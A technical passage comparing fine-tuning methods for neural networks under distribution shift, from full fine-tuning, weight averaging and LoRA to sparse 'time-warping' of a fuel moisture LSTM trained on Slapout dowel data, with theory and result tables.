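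The miniature network from the discussion of surgical fine-tuning shows how this happens. It predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the output layer. Suppose pretraining has already found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the correct target rule is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Fine-tuning then only needs to learn v = 2. As before, x₂ is zero in every target example.

Because x₂ is zero, b₂ never changes. The other two weights change together, and v² − b₁² again stays constant. If v starts at 0, this quantity stays at −1, and training stops when v·b₁ = 2.

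| Training | v | b₁ | b₂ | Response to x₁ | Response to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All weights, starting from v = 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| All weights, starting from v = 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Every version fits the target examples, but full fine-tuning gives the wrong response to x₂. Stopping early leaves a larger error, because the response to x₂ equals v, which only rises towards 1.25 during training.

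Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks with two layers. Their proof rests on the same two facts. Features do not change in directions absent from the training inputs, so accurate predictions there require the output layer to come close to its ideal value v\*. But the output layer can only move far if the features in the training directions move too, and those features then no longer suit v\*. At every moment in training, the network is therefore wrong about some inputs. In symbols, the mean squared error L on shifted data satisfies

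√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖)/(1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

Here k is the number of features, w is the correct linear rule, and ε bounds the error in the pretrained features. The angle θ describes how the pretrained features align with the directions missing from the training data, and σ measures how much the shifted data vary in their least variable direction. φ measures how bad the initial output layer is. The bound is highest when the features are good and the output layer is bad. If the features are poor enough, the bracket is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

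The fuel moisture network predicts moisture in both tasks, so it keeps a trained output layer. This makes it closer to the table's third row than to its second, so its distortion should be smaller, though not zero, because readings from a single weather site don't vary in some directions, such as elevation.

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten image datasets with distribution shifts. One was FMoW, the satellite image dataset that Lee and colleagues also used. For this dataset, the models were trained on images from North America and tested on images from Africa and Europe. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

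| Training | Same kind of data, average | Shifted data, average | FMoW, North America | FMoW, Africa and Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 32.0 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 36.6 |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 36.8 |

On images like the training data, full fine-tuning did better than training only the output layer, but it did worse on eight of the ten shifted sets. The two exceptions were the sets most like the training data. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted images, which a real user could not do, raised full fine-tuning's score to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer under the same rule.

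The quality of the pretrained network also mattered. With a weaker one, full fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted animal photographs, compared with 66% for training only the output layer.

The evidence for the mechanism is less clear than that for the effect. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training data by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas in the linear theory features in unseen directions do not move at all.

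### Remedies that still train every weight

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, shown in the table's last row, is to train the output layer first and then fine-tune everything. The output layer is nearly right when full fine-tuning begins, so it passes much smaller errors down to the features, which changed 17 to 19 times less than under ordinary fine-tuning. The method matched or beat full fine-tuning on all ten shifted sets, but for African and European satellite images it was only 0.2 points better than leaving the features unchanged.

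Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, instead repaired the network after training. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of the pretrained parameters θ₀ and the fine-tuned parameters θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁.

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing better is known. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that performs badly, because matching units in the two networks compute different features. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and usually stays in a region where every point on the line between θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights has low error.

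The table shows results for CLIP, which Nguyen and colleagues also tuned. The iWildCam rows give an F1 score averaged over species. F1 accounts for both missed animals and false identifications. The other rows give accuracy in per cent.

| Test data | No adaptation | Full fine-tuning | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Five shifted versions of ImageNet | 73.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 |
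| FMoW, same period | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| FMoW, later years, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam, same cameras | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, cameras in new places | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

The FMoW test differs from Kumar and colleagues' version. Its training images cover all the world's regions, and its shifted images come from later years, so it tests transfer to new times more than to new places. In the last four rows, CLIP did poorly without adaptation, and full fine-tuning raised its scores by more than 20 points even on the shifted images. On ImageNet, where CLIP was already good, full fine-tuning lowered its scores on the shifted versions by almost five points. Averaging improved on full fine-tuning in both cases.

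A third remedy adds a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training error, which discourages parameters from moving far from θ₀. Wortsman and colleagues tried this, along with lower learning rates, shorter training and early stopping. None matched averaging's best combinations of accuracy on ordinary and shifted data.

These results also weaken the argument that small learning rates make full fine-tuning safe. Learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on shifted images differed by as much as 8 points. A modeller who sees only data from the adaptation site cannot reliably tell which rate is safe.

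Averaging and a distance penalty also can't supply information that the site lacks. In the elevation example, where the right correction is c everywhere, training both parameters at elevation 3 gave only 0.4c at elevation 1 and −0.2c at elevation −1. Averaging the original and trained parameters equally halves these corrections to 0.2c and −0.1c, and reduces the correction at the site itself from c to 0.5c. The result is slightly better at elevation −1 and worse at the other two. A weak distance penalty changes nothing, because gradient descent has already found the parameters nearest the original ones that fit the site. A strong penalty shrinks the correction everywhere, as averaging does.

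Averaging has done better in later tests than training the output layer first. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) lists results for four fine-tuning methods on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it. Mean accuracy on the shifted sets was 60.8% for WiSE-FT, the averaging method, 60.0% for LoRA and 54.1% for output-layer-first training, which was also the least accurate on ImageNet. The list doesn't include ordinary full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether output-layer-first training still improves on that.

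Averaging also has limits. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combined it with a different way of fine-tuning and found that an even average was no longer close to the best, possibly because the fine-tuned weights had left the low-error region around the pretrained network.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) offers qualified support for distance penalties. It penalised changes to LoRA's weights according to their estimated harm to performance on the source data. This preserved about 4 percentage points of source accuracy that ordinary LoRA lost. Stronger penalties preserved more, but the model learned the new task less well or more slowly.

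### LoRA and full fine-tuning in language models

The largest comparisons between full and restricted updates use language models. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) adapted Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, to programming and mathematics. One set of experiments used up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw text, and the other used about 73 million tokens of programming exercises with answers and 103 million of mathematical ones. They measured learning with tests of the new skill, and forgetting with the average score on three older tests of common sense and school science. The table gives scores in per cent, with LoRA at rank 256 unless marked.

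| Training data | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA | Older tests, full fine-tuning | Older tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Code, exercises | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, exercises | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The new-skill figures are each method's best, and the scores on the older tests do not always come from the same point in training.

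On raw text, LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning at every rank. On the exercises it could match full fine-tuning, but for code this took a rank of 256, and the more usual rank of 16 reached only 35.8%. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning changed the weights by an amount whose rank was 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow, which likely explains the gap. They suggest that lower ranks were enough for the mathematical exercises because these are written in English and so are closer to what the model had already learned.

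LoRA's smaller losses on the older tests could mean that it had learned less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

*Least but not Last* (2026) also found that the outcome varies with the task. On one task, the two methods were about equally accurate (92.9% for full fine-tuning and 93.0% for LoRA), but LoRA forgot slightly more (6.6 against 5.3). On another, LoRA was more accurate (90.1% against 87.6%) and forgot less (0.4 against 2.7).

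These results suggest that LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well when the dataset is modest and the new task is close to the old one, provided that LoRA's rank and learning rate have been tuned. Full fine-tuning performs better when there is a lot to learn and enough data to learn it from.

### When learning less helps

Tests of forgetting measure whether a model retains old skills, so they give only indirect evidence of how well it performs the new task in a new place. A model fine-tuned for twigs no longer has to predict 10-hour sticks, though it still needs what it learned from the source data about mountains and plains. Tests of LoRA-adapted satellite models in new regions give direct evidence.

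A simple calculation shows how learning less can help or harm. Suppose the target site calls for a correction with two parts. One has size s and applies everywhere, like the faster response of a twig. The other has size p, is peculiar to the site, and is as likely to push predictions up as down. If a method learns a fraction a of the whole correction, its expected squared error at a place without the peculiarity is

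(1 − a)²·s² + a²·p².

The error is lowest when a = s²/(s² + p²). If s is 4 percentage points of moisture and p is 2, the unadapted model has an RMSE of 4 and the fully adapted one an RMSE of 2. Learning 80% of the correction would reduce the RMSE slightly further, to 1.8. If s is 2 and p is 4, the unadapted model has an RMSE of 2, full adaptation doubles it to 4, and the best fraction to learn is only 20%.

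This explains why an average of the old and new weights can do better than either, and why the best amount to restrain fine-tuning depends on the problem. Using theory to choose which parameters to change is an attempt to avoid this compromise by learning only the shared part.

In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning both helped and harmed performance. Their simulated robot arm had to place one of four objects in one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 combinations. They first trained a network on only four combinations that together included every object, container and button, and it succeeded on 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. After fine-tuning on one demonstration of each of the 64 combinations, it succeeded on 54.7%. A network trained from scratch with the same amount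 of data did much worse.

Training on 16 combinations chosen to include every pair of choices worked far better from the start, with 78.2% success on the other 48. Fine-tuning a network pretrained on this set could lower its success on those 48, even though it used the same 64 demonstrations. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible because fine-tuning drew 320,000 training samples from just those demonstrations.

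The fine-tuning data included every combination, so the "unseen" combinations were new only to the pretrained network. Wang and colleagues kept the image-processing part of the network frozen and did not try sparse updates. Their results therefore help show when to fine-tune heavily, but not whether a smaller change would have worked better.

### Where the position is strongest

The case for fine-tuning most of the weights is strongest when the pretrained model performs badly on the target, as in the satellite, wildlife and robot experiments, because there is a lot of room for improvement and little existing performance to damage. The case is also stronger when the target data cover the kinds of variation the model will encounter. In the robot study, 16 or 32 demonstrations spread evenly over pairs of choices led to more success on unseen combinations than the same number chosen at random.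 A validation set from another place or period also helps, because accuracy at the adaptation site is a poor guide to the right learning rate.

Full fine-tuning of the fuel moisture network at Slapout meets these conditions only in part. A network trained on 10-hour sticks is likely to be badly wrong about twigs and logs, so it has a lot to learn. Its output layer already predicts the right quantity. But the target readings all come from one location, and there is no second site for checking how far the training should go.

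## Does changing fewer parameters reduce overfitting to one place?

A network adapted at one site may predict poorly at others because it fitted noise, such as the error from a badly weighed dowel, or because it correctly learned something that holds only at that site. Statistical theory mostly concerns the first problem, which fitting fewer parameters tends to reduce. Whether fitting fewer parameters also reduces the second depends on how the sites differ.

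### When only a few coefficients differ

*Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) studies a simple version of the problem. In both the source task and the target task, the outcome is a weighted sum of the same d inputs, plus noise. Only h of the d weights differ between the tasks, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Bastani's method first fits the source data by ordinary least squares. It then fits the target data with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute changes from the source coefficients. This lasso penalty leaves many coefficients at their source values and changes the others only where the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty.

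Suppose a model has d coefficients, h of which differ between source and target. We have n target readings with noise of standard deviation σ, and we measure error as the sum of the coefficients' absolute errors. Least squares on the target data alone then has an error of at least order dσ/√n. If source data are plentiful, Bastani's method lowers this to about hσ/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of target readings needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with h² instead of d². If two of 100 coefficients changed, d²/h² is 2,500, although constants and logarithmic factors make the actual saving smaller.

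Not knowing which coefficients changed introduces only the logarithmic factor. The result therefore supports making a sparse change even without a theory that picks the parameters in advance. Bastani also proved that averaging the source and target coefficients can improve on the better of the two by at most a constant factor, though that can still be useful. This averaging is the linear counterpart of the weight averaging that Wortsman and colleagues used.

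The gain depends on only a few coefficients differing between source and target. Bastani simulated 1,000 source readings and 150 target readings, each with 100 inputs. When about ten coefficients differed, the method predicted almost as well as one given the true difference. When all 100 differed, it was only slightly better than a weighted fit to both datasets and much less accurate than the method given the true difference.

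Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, showed that this limit is unavoidable. They assumed that only q of the target's own coefficients are nonzero, and that the source coefficients differ from the target's in at most h places. With N source readings, the squared error of the coefficients is of the order

q·log d/(N + n) + min(h, q)·log d/n.

The first term is small when source data are plentiful. The second is the error from learning the difference from target data, and once h reaches q, it is as large as the error from ignoring the source data. Li and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no method has a better rate in the worst case.

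Transfer can even do harm. Li and colleagues simulated 150 target readings and 20 source datasets of 100 readings each. The useful source datasets differed from the target in 2 to 12 of 500 coefficients, and the others differed in 50. When few of the source datasets were useful, a method that treated all 20 as useful did worse than one that used only the target data.

Li and colleagues doubt that most coefficients would be exactly the same in both tasks, because rescaling the outcome alone can make them differ. Their main results therefore assume a limit on the total size of the differences rather than on their number.

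Whether a difference is sparse also depends on how the model's parameters are defined. In the time-lag equation, going from 10-hour to 1-hour fuel changes one constant. A linear model could instead predict moisture from the equilibrium level in the current hour and each hour before it. Its coefficients would be 0.095, 0.086, 0.078 and so on for 10-hour fuel, and 0.632, 0.233, 0.086 and so on for 1-hour fuel. The same physical change alters every coefficient in this model, so the theory for sparse differences guarantees little. Time-warping relies on the gate biases of a trained LSTM describing the change compactly.

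A sparse difference can also be specific to one place. Bastani tested the method on predicting diabetes, with 980 patients from two larger healthcare providers as the source and 301 patients from a smaller one as the target. The method often changed the coefficient for a recorded diagnosis of obesity. That diagnosis was recorded for 5.6% of the source patients and 0.9% of the target patients, although their body mass index was similar. Staff at the providers probably filled in the records differently. Correcting for this makes sense at the target provider but could be wrong at another.

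Both papers bound the error in the target task's coefficients, which limits the error on new readings from that task. But if Colorado's coefficients differ from Oklahoma's, an accurate estimate of Oklahoma's doesn't guarantee accurate predictions in Colorado.

### Counting the fitted numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many numbers must be fitted to adapt a neural network. They wrote the adapted parameters as θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the starting parameters, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of fitted numbers. Training adjusts only z, but this changes every parameter in the network. They looked for the shortest z that reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score.

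The language model RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of parameters, but it needed only 322 fitted numbers to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 207 when some of them set a separate scale for each layer. The training set had about 3,700 sentence pairs. The 90% standard is lenient, since a method passes with 76.5% accuracy if full fine-tuning reaches 85%. Even so, adjusting a few hundred numbers in random directions recovered most of full fine-tuning's accuracy without any theory about where the tasks differ.

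For models trained this way, Aghajanyan and colleagues proved that the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most on the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of fitted numbers and n is the number of training examples. The bound doesn't depend on the network's total number of parameters or, as with the bound from Cadenhead and colleagues, on how many of them change. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, because nobody had shown that it keeps to so few directions.

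Time-warping allows a more exact calculation. Hirschi's grid search compares 625 versions of a network trained without the target data. If the n target readings are independent and the error measure runs from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between measured and true error for all 625 versions at once. With 95% probability, the gap is at most √(ln 25,000/(2n)), or 0.07 for 962 readings. Dowel readings from the same storm are not independent, and if the 962 are worth only 100 independent ones, the limit rises to 0.23, which is still informative. For full fine-tuning, with k = 21,825 parameters and n = 704 readings, √(k/n) is 5.6, and a limit above 1 is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1 on this error measure.

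This is good evidence that time-warping will not fit much noise. But "new data" here means more readings from the same distribution of weather and dowels at Slapout.

### Stability and distance moved

Another argument for sparse tuning is that it makes the result depend less on any single example. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, considered how much the error on one training example changes if training leaves that example out. Under several assumptions, the average change is at most

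2ρ²/((Λ + 2(1 − p))·n).

Here p is the share of parameters that training can change, ρ limits how quickly the error changes as the parameters move, and Λ is the smallest curvature of the training error at the solution. A smaller p lowers the limit, which Fu and colleagues use to derive a tighter bound on the error for new data.

The limit given by the formula differs much more between full fine-tuning and partial freezing than between one sparse method and another. If Λ is zero, which is plausible when a network has more parameters than readings, the limit is 1/(1 − p) times ρ²/n. For the fuel moisture network, 1/(1 − p) is 8.3 with the dense and output layers frozen, 1.14 with the LSTM layer frozen and 1.01 with time-warping. Full fine-tuning has no finite limit. Changing 0.6% of the parameters instead of 12% therefore lowers the limit very little.

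The derivation also replaces strict freezing with a penalty on how far the frozen parameters move, averaged over random choices of which to freeze. It can't show that one choice of parameters is better than another.

In experiments on seven language tasks, Fu and colleagues let each sparse method train 0.5% of the parameters. Average scores were 74.8 for full fine-tuning, 74.6 for a random subset and 77.1 for their own selection method. Training fewer parameters therefore did not by itself raise the average score. When they reduced the share too far, the model could no longer fit the training data and scores fell sharply.

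They also repeated the training after removing a random tenth of the examples, with similar results. Removing a random tenth of the Slapout readings would still leave readings from nearly every storm, all from the same site. Measuring how much a model depends on one place would require removing all the data from a place.

Other bounds depend on how far the parameters move. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) uses the PAC-Bayes approach, which compares a random cloud of networks centred on the adapted parameters θ₁ with a cloud centred on the pretrained parameters θ₀. If both clouds have variance v in every direction, the bound includes the term

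‖θ₁ − θ₀‖²/(2nv).

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) applies similar reasoning to small local datasets. It argues that the distance the parameters may move from their pretrained values grows in proportion to the number of local readings, so a model trained on a small sample should stay close to its pretrained state. This keeps the gap between training error and error on new data small, but both errors can still be large if the pretrained model is poor. The bound in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) depends on the distance from the starting parameters, not on how well the starting model performs.

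By this measure, time-warping looks worse than gentle full fine-tuning, because its two shifts move the network further. However, a PAC-Bayes analysis can use any cloud chosen before seeing the target data. Hirschi used theory to choose the two directions of change in advance, so the cloud can vary only in the two shifts. This reduces the squared distance from about 322 to 1.31² + 1.82², or 5.0.

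Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, adapted an image classifier to five datasets and measured how far its parameters moved and its test error on each. Datasets that required larger moves tended to have larger test errors. With full fine-tuning, the distance divided by √n was 1.2 for a set of common objects, with a test error of 4.6%, and 2.4 for bird species, with a test error of 21.0%. But training only the last layer, which moved the network much less, gave a test error of 35.1% on the birds. A large move is probably at least as much a sign of a difficult task as a cause of error.

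All these bounds on networks assume that new data resemble the adaptation data, unless they include terms for the difference. *The Geometry of Robustness* adds two such terms. The first is the largest discrepancy between domains, which here would be places, and the second is the lowest combined error that a single model could achieve across them. Collecting more readings from one site does not reduce either term.

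Changing fewer parameters leaves fewer models to choose from. This can reduce the discrepancy, which depends on how much more two of these models can disagree in one place than in the other. But the best of the remaining models may fit both places worse. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurements from the second place.

### A linear model with several sites

An invented example shows how these effects can add up. A linear model has d standardised, uncorrelated inputs, and the noise in the outcome has variance σ². Each site's coefficients are the sum of the pretrained coefficients, a change shared by all sites, and deviations specific to that site. The deviations are independent, each with variance τ².

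The full fit uses n readings from one site to estimate all d coefficients. The sparse fit uses the same readings to estimate k of them and leaves the others at their pretrained values, so it misses part of the shared change. The squares of the missed changes add up to b².

The inputs are standardised and uncorrelated, so the expected squared prediction error, excluding unavoidable noise, is the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Each fitted coefficient adds about σ²/n from estimation error. At a new site, it adds another 2τ² because it includes the old site's deviation and lacks the new site's. An unfitted coefficient adds τ² at either site because it lacks the local deviation, plus its share of b².

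| Method | Excess error at the adaptation site | Excess error at a new site |
|---|---|---|
| Full fit | dσ²/n | d(2τ² + σ²/n) |
| Sparse fit | kσ²/n + (d − k)τ² + b² | k(2τ² + σ²/n) + (d − k)τ² + b² |

With d = 100, k = 2, n = 500, σ² = 1, τ² = 0.01 and b² = 0.5, the full fit has the lower excess error at the adaptation site, about 0.20 compared with 1.48 for the sparse fit. At a new site, the sparse fit has the lower excess error, about 1.52 compared with 2.20 for the full fit.

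Now suppose the n readings come in equal numbers from m sites. The site deviations partly cancel in the fitted coefficients and contribute τ²/m instead of τ². At a new site, the full fit has an error of d(τ² + τ²/m + σ²/n), and the sparse fit has k(τ² + τ²/m + σ²/n) + (d − k)τ² + b². Subtracting one from the other shows that the sparse fit wins when

b² < (d − k)(τ²/m + σ²/n).

The left side is the shared change the sparse fit misses. The right side is the error the full fit adds to the other d − k coefficients by learning old deviations and noise. With one site, the right side is 1.18, so the sparse fit has the lower error. Unlimited readings from that site would lower the right side only to 0.98, still well above 0.5. But if the 500 readings come from 20 sites, the right side falls to 0.245 and the full fit again has the lower error, 1.25 against about 1.5.

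The last result makes the full fit look better than it should, because the formulas treat the inputs as exactly uncorrelated within each site's sample, which is impossible with 25 readings of 100 inputs. If the inputs were drawn at random and the models were fitted by ordinary least squares, the two methods would have about the same error. The full fit is clearly better with 500 readings at each of the 20 sites, where its error is about 1.07 and the other method's is 1.50.

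In this model, a good theory helps by making b² small. If the theory picks the wrong coefficients and b² exceeds 1.18, the full fit is better at a new site, even after training at only one site. The sparse fit's advantage also depends on the assumption that site deviations are spread evenly over all the coefficients. If they are concentrated in the two fitted coefficients, as with the obesity records, the sparse fit learns those deviations too.

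Early stopping and weight averaging fall between the sparse and full fits because they make only part of the full fit's change. Suppose the squared shared changes in the two fitted coefficients sum to 2. Zero-shot use then has an error of 3.5 at any site. Making 68% of the full fit's change gives an error of 1.81 at a new site, which is better than the full fit but worse than the sparse one. Someone who could test only at the adaptation site would choose 95% instead, which gives an error of 2.08 at a new site.

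### Inputs that never vary at the site

The linear model assumes that every input varies at the adaptation site, but latitude, longitude and elevation are constant there. This is why the correction in the earlier elevation example was wrong at other sites. The size of the error depends on the training rule.

Suppose a location input has the constant value c = 2 at the site, and the model needs a correction of +1 there. Plain gradient descent from the pretrained values changes the weight c times as much as the bias, so the bias rises by 0.2 and the weight by 0.4. At another site, where c = −1, the same changes give a correction of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If the right correction is +1 everywhere, the adapted model is worse there than the pretrained one.

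Other training rules give different numbers. The Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's steps by the size of its recent gradients, so it moves the weight and the bias by equal amounts. A weak lasso penalty on both changes puts the whole correction into the weight, because that requires the smallest total change.

| Training rule | Change in bias | Change in weight | Correction at c = 2 | Correction at c = −1 |
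|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.2 | 0.4 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Adam | 0.33 | 0.33 | +1 | 0 |
| Weak lasso penalty | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

The lasso changes only one parameter and gives the worst result at the second site. This doesn't contradict Bastani's theorem, which assumes that the target data can distinguish the coefficients that changed from the others. That assumption fails here because one input is constant, so the data can't separate its effect from the bias.

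Several constant inputs make the problem worse. If three location inputs all equal 1 at the adaptation site, plain gradient descent raises the bias and each weight by 0.25. At a site where all three equal −1, the correction is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

Two simple methods can prevent this without restricting the network to two fitted numbers. In the fuel moisture network, the three location inputs enter through 768 weights, or 3.5% of the parameters. The first method is to freeze those weights and train the other 21,057 parameters. The second is to measure location relative to the adaptation site and adjust the biases to keep the pretrained predictions the same. Then c is zero at that site, the location weights have zero gradient, and the whole correction goes into the bias. Both methods assume that the correction is the same everywhere. Testing whether elevation affects twigs differently from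 10-hour sticks would require data from a second elevation.

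## The fuel moisture experiment: two fitted numbers against thousands

In the linear model, fitting every coefficient gives lower error at the adaptation site, but a small, well-chosen change can give lower error elsewhere. Hirschi compared methods with a real network using data from only one site, Slapout, so the comparison tests this pattern at the adaptation site but not elsewhere.

### The wood and the measurements

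Fuel moisture is the weight of water in a piece of wood divided by the weight of the same wood when dry, so soaked wood can exceed 100%. The automatic sensor on a weather station is a half-inch pine dowel with a probe inside, so it measures only 10-hour fuel. For the other sizes, field crews collect and weigh natural twigs and logs across the United States, but only about every two weeks, and they don't always record the time of day.

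J. D. Carlson and colleagues published the Slapout study in 2007. It is unusual because its crew weighed dowels of all four sizes at one site. They usually took readings at about 13:00 and 22:00, but not in rain or while the wood had water on it, because surface water would have counted as moisture.

| Fuel | Diameter (inches) | Training readings | Validation readings | Test readings | Moisture over the study |
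|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour | Under ¼ | 704 | 258 | 271 | 0% to 109% |
| 10-hour | ¼ to 1 | 704 | 258 | 270 | 2% to 64% |
| 100-hour | 1 to 3 | 481 | 184 | 206 | 5% to 36% |
| 1,000-hour | 3 to 8 | 482 | 183 | 209 | 5% to 28% |

The validation readings come from the four and a half months between the end of the training year and the start of the test period on 13 August 1997. The 10-hour dowels served only to check the source network before any adaptation.

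### The source network

Hirschi puts the source training set at over 65 million hourly readings from the Rocky Mountain region in 2023 and 2024. That figure must count many readings more than once. The paper that introduced the network, *A Recurrent Neural Network for Forecasting Dead Fuel Moisture Content* (Hirschi, Mandel and colleagues, 2026), lists 161 stations in the region, which could produce at most 2.8 million hourly readings in two years. The network trained on 48-hour sequences cut from the records, and the same reading probably appears in many overlapping sequences. Even 2.8 million is about 4,000 times the number of training readings for 1-hour fuel.

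Across 500 repeats of the 2024 test, each with 16 withheld stations, the RMSE was 3.02 percentage points. This was lower than the RMSE of a time-lag model, a model built from decision trees, and a historical average for the place and season.

For the transfer experiment, Hirschi trained the network 100 times on both years of data. The runs differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training samples and the stations used for validation. Each adaptation method then started from each of these 100 networks.

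### The six methods

The comparison included full fine-tuning, time-warping and both kinds of freezing. A fifth method, "no transfer", trained a network of the same design from random weights on the Slapout data alone. This network left out latitude, longitude and elevation, which never vary in that data and would have slowed training. The sixth method combined time-warping with full fine-tuning. According to the thesis, Hirschi fine-tuned the network for every pair of shifts and kept the version that did best on the validation data. The paper by Hirschi and colleagues instead describes choosing the shifts first and fine-tuning afterwards.

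The methods that train weights used 48-hour stretches of weather, each containing about four dowel readings. A new stretch began every 12 hours, for a total of 727, and the network's memory started empty each time. This limits what a network can learn about wood whose moisture changes slowly. In 48 hours, a 1,000-hour log closes less than 5% of the gap between its current moisture and equilibrium, so its moisture depends mostly on weather from before the stretch began. Hirschi also reused the source network's training settings, so full fine-tuning might have done better with a learning rate chosen for the new task.

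These methods used the validation period, the months just before the test, to decide when to stop training, while the grid search for time-warping also fitted the two shifts to it. This slightly favours time-warping in the comparison, though the extra readings probably help little when fitting only two numbers.

### Errors in the test period

The table gives each network method's mean RMSE in percentage points of moisture, followed by the standard deviation over the 100 runs. The last two rows are simpler models that Hirschi fitted directly to the Slapout readings. Both predict moisture from the current weather alone. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

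| Method | Fitted numbers | 1-hour, all readings | 1-hour, up to 30% moisture | 100-hour | 1,000-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 21,057 | 6.31 ± 0.40 | 3.60 ± 0.29 | 2.60 ± 0.44 | 2.16 ± 0.31 |
| Full fine-tuning | 21,825 | 5.31 ± 0.38 | 3.59 ± 0.29 | 1.75 ± 0.29 | 2.13 ± 0.14 |
| LSTM layer frozen | 2,625 | 6.06 ± 0.36 | 4.69 ± 0.45 | 2.25 ± 0.34 | 2.33 ± 0.20 |
| Dense and output layers frozen | 19,200 | 5.39 ± 0.43 | 3.30 ± 0.27 | 2.15 ± 0.38 | 2.33 ± 0.21 |
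| Time-warping | 2 | 10.29 ± 0.23 | 3.35 ± 0.25 | 2.38 ± 0.28 | 2.22 ± 0.43 |
| Time-warping, then fine-tuning | 21,825 | 5.26 ± 0.71 | 3.69 ± 0.53 | 2.00 ± 0.40 | 1.94 ± 0.27 |
| Linear regression | – | 8.81 | 4.73 | 3.00 | 2.47 |
| XGBoost | – | 8.15 | 5.03 | 2.86 | 2.61 |

Time-warping did well for a method that fits two numbers, except on 1-hour fuel above 30% moisture. Its error was far higher than that of full fine-tuning across all 1-hour readings, but slightly lower on those up to 30% moisture. On 100-hour fuel, full fine-tuning had an error about a quarter lower. On 1,000-hour fuel, the two were nearly equal.

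Time-warping's small advantage on the drier twigs comes from its smaller bias. Full fine-tuning predicted 1.43 points too low on average for these readings, and time-warping 0.28 points too high. With each method's bias subtracted, both have an error of about 3.3 points. Hirschi suggests that fine-tuning gave up accuracy on drier twigs to reduce the very large errors after rain. Training on squared error does weight soaked twigs heavily, but fitting them better should push predictions up, and fine-tuning's predictions for the drier twigs were too low.

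The no-transfer results show that pretraining did not always help much. It cut the error for 100-hour fuel from 2.60 to 1.75 under full fine-tuning, but made almost no difference for 1,000-hour fuel or the drier twigs. On 1,000-hour fuel, time-warping did slightly worse than the network trained without 10-hour data.

Hirschi does not report how well the unadapted 10-hour network predicts the other three sizes, so we can't tell how much of time-warping's accuracy comes from its two fitted numbers and how much from the source network.

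Moisture varies less in larger wood, so the lower errors there also don't mean that the networks predict it better. The reported R² values imply that moisture in the test period had a standard deviation of about 6.2 points for the drier twigs, 4.4 for 100-hour fuel and 3.3 for 1,000-hour fuel.

### Sensors that stop at 27%

Time-warping's error of 10.29 comes almost entirely from soaked twigs. Only 24 of the 271 test readings exceeded 30% moisture, but the two sets of 1-hour results together imply that those 24 readings account for about 90% of the squared error. The typical error on those readings was about 33 percentage points for time-warping and 14 for full fine-tuning.

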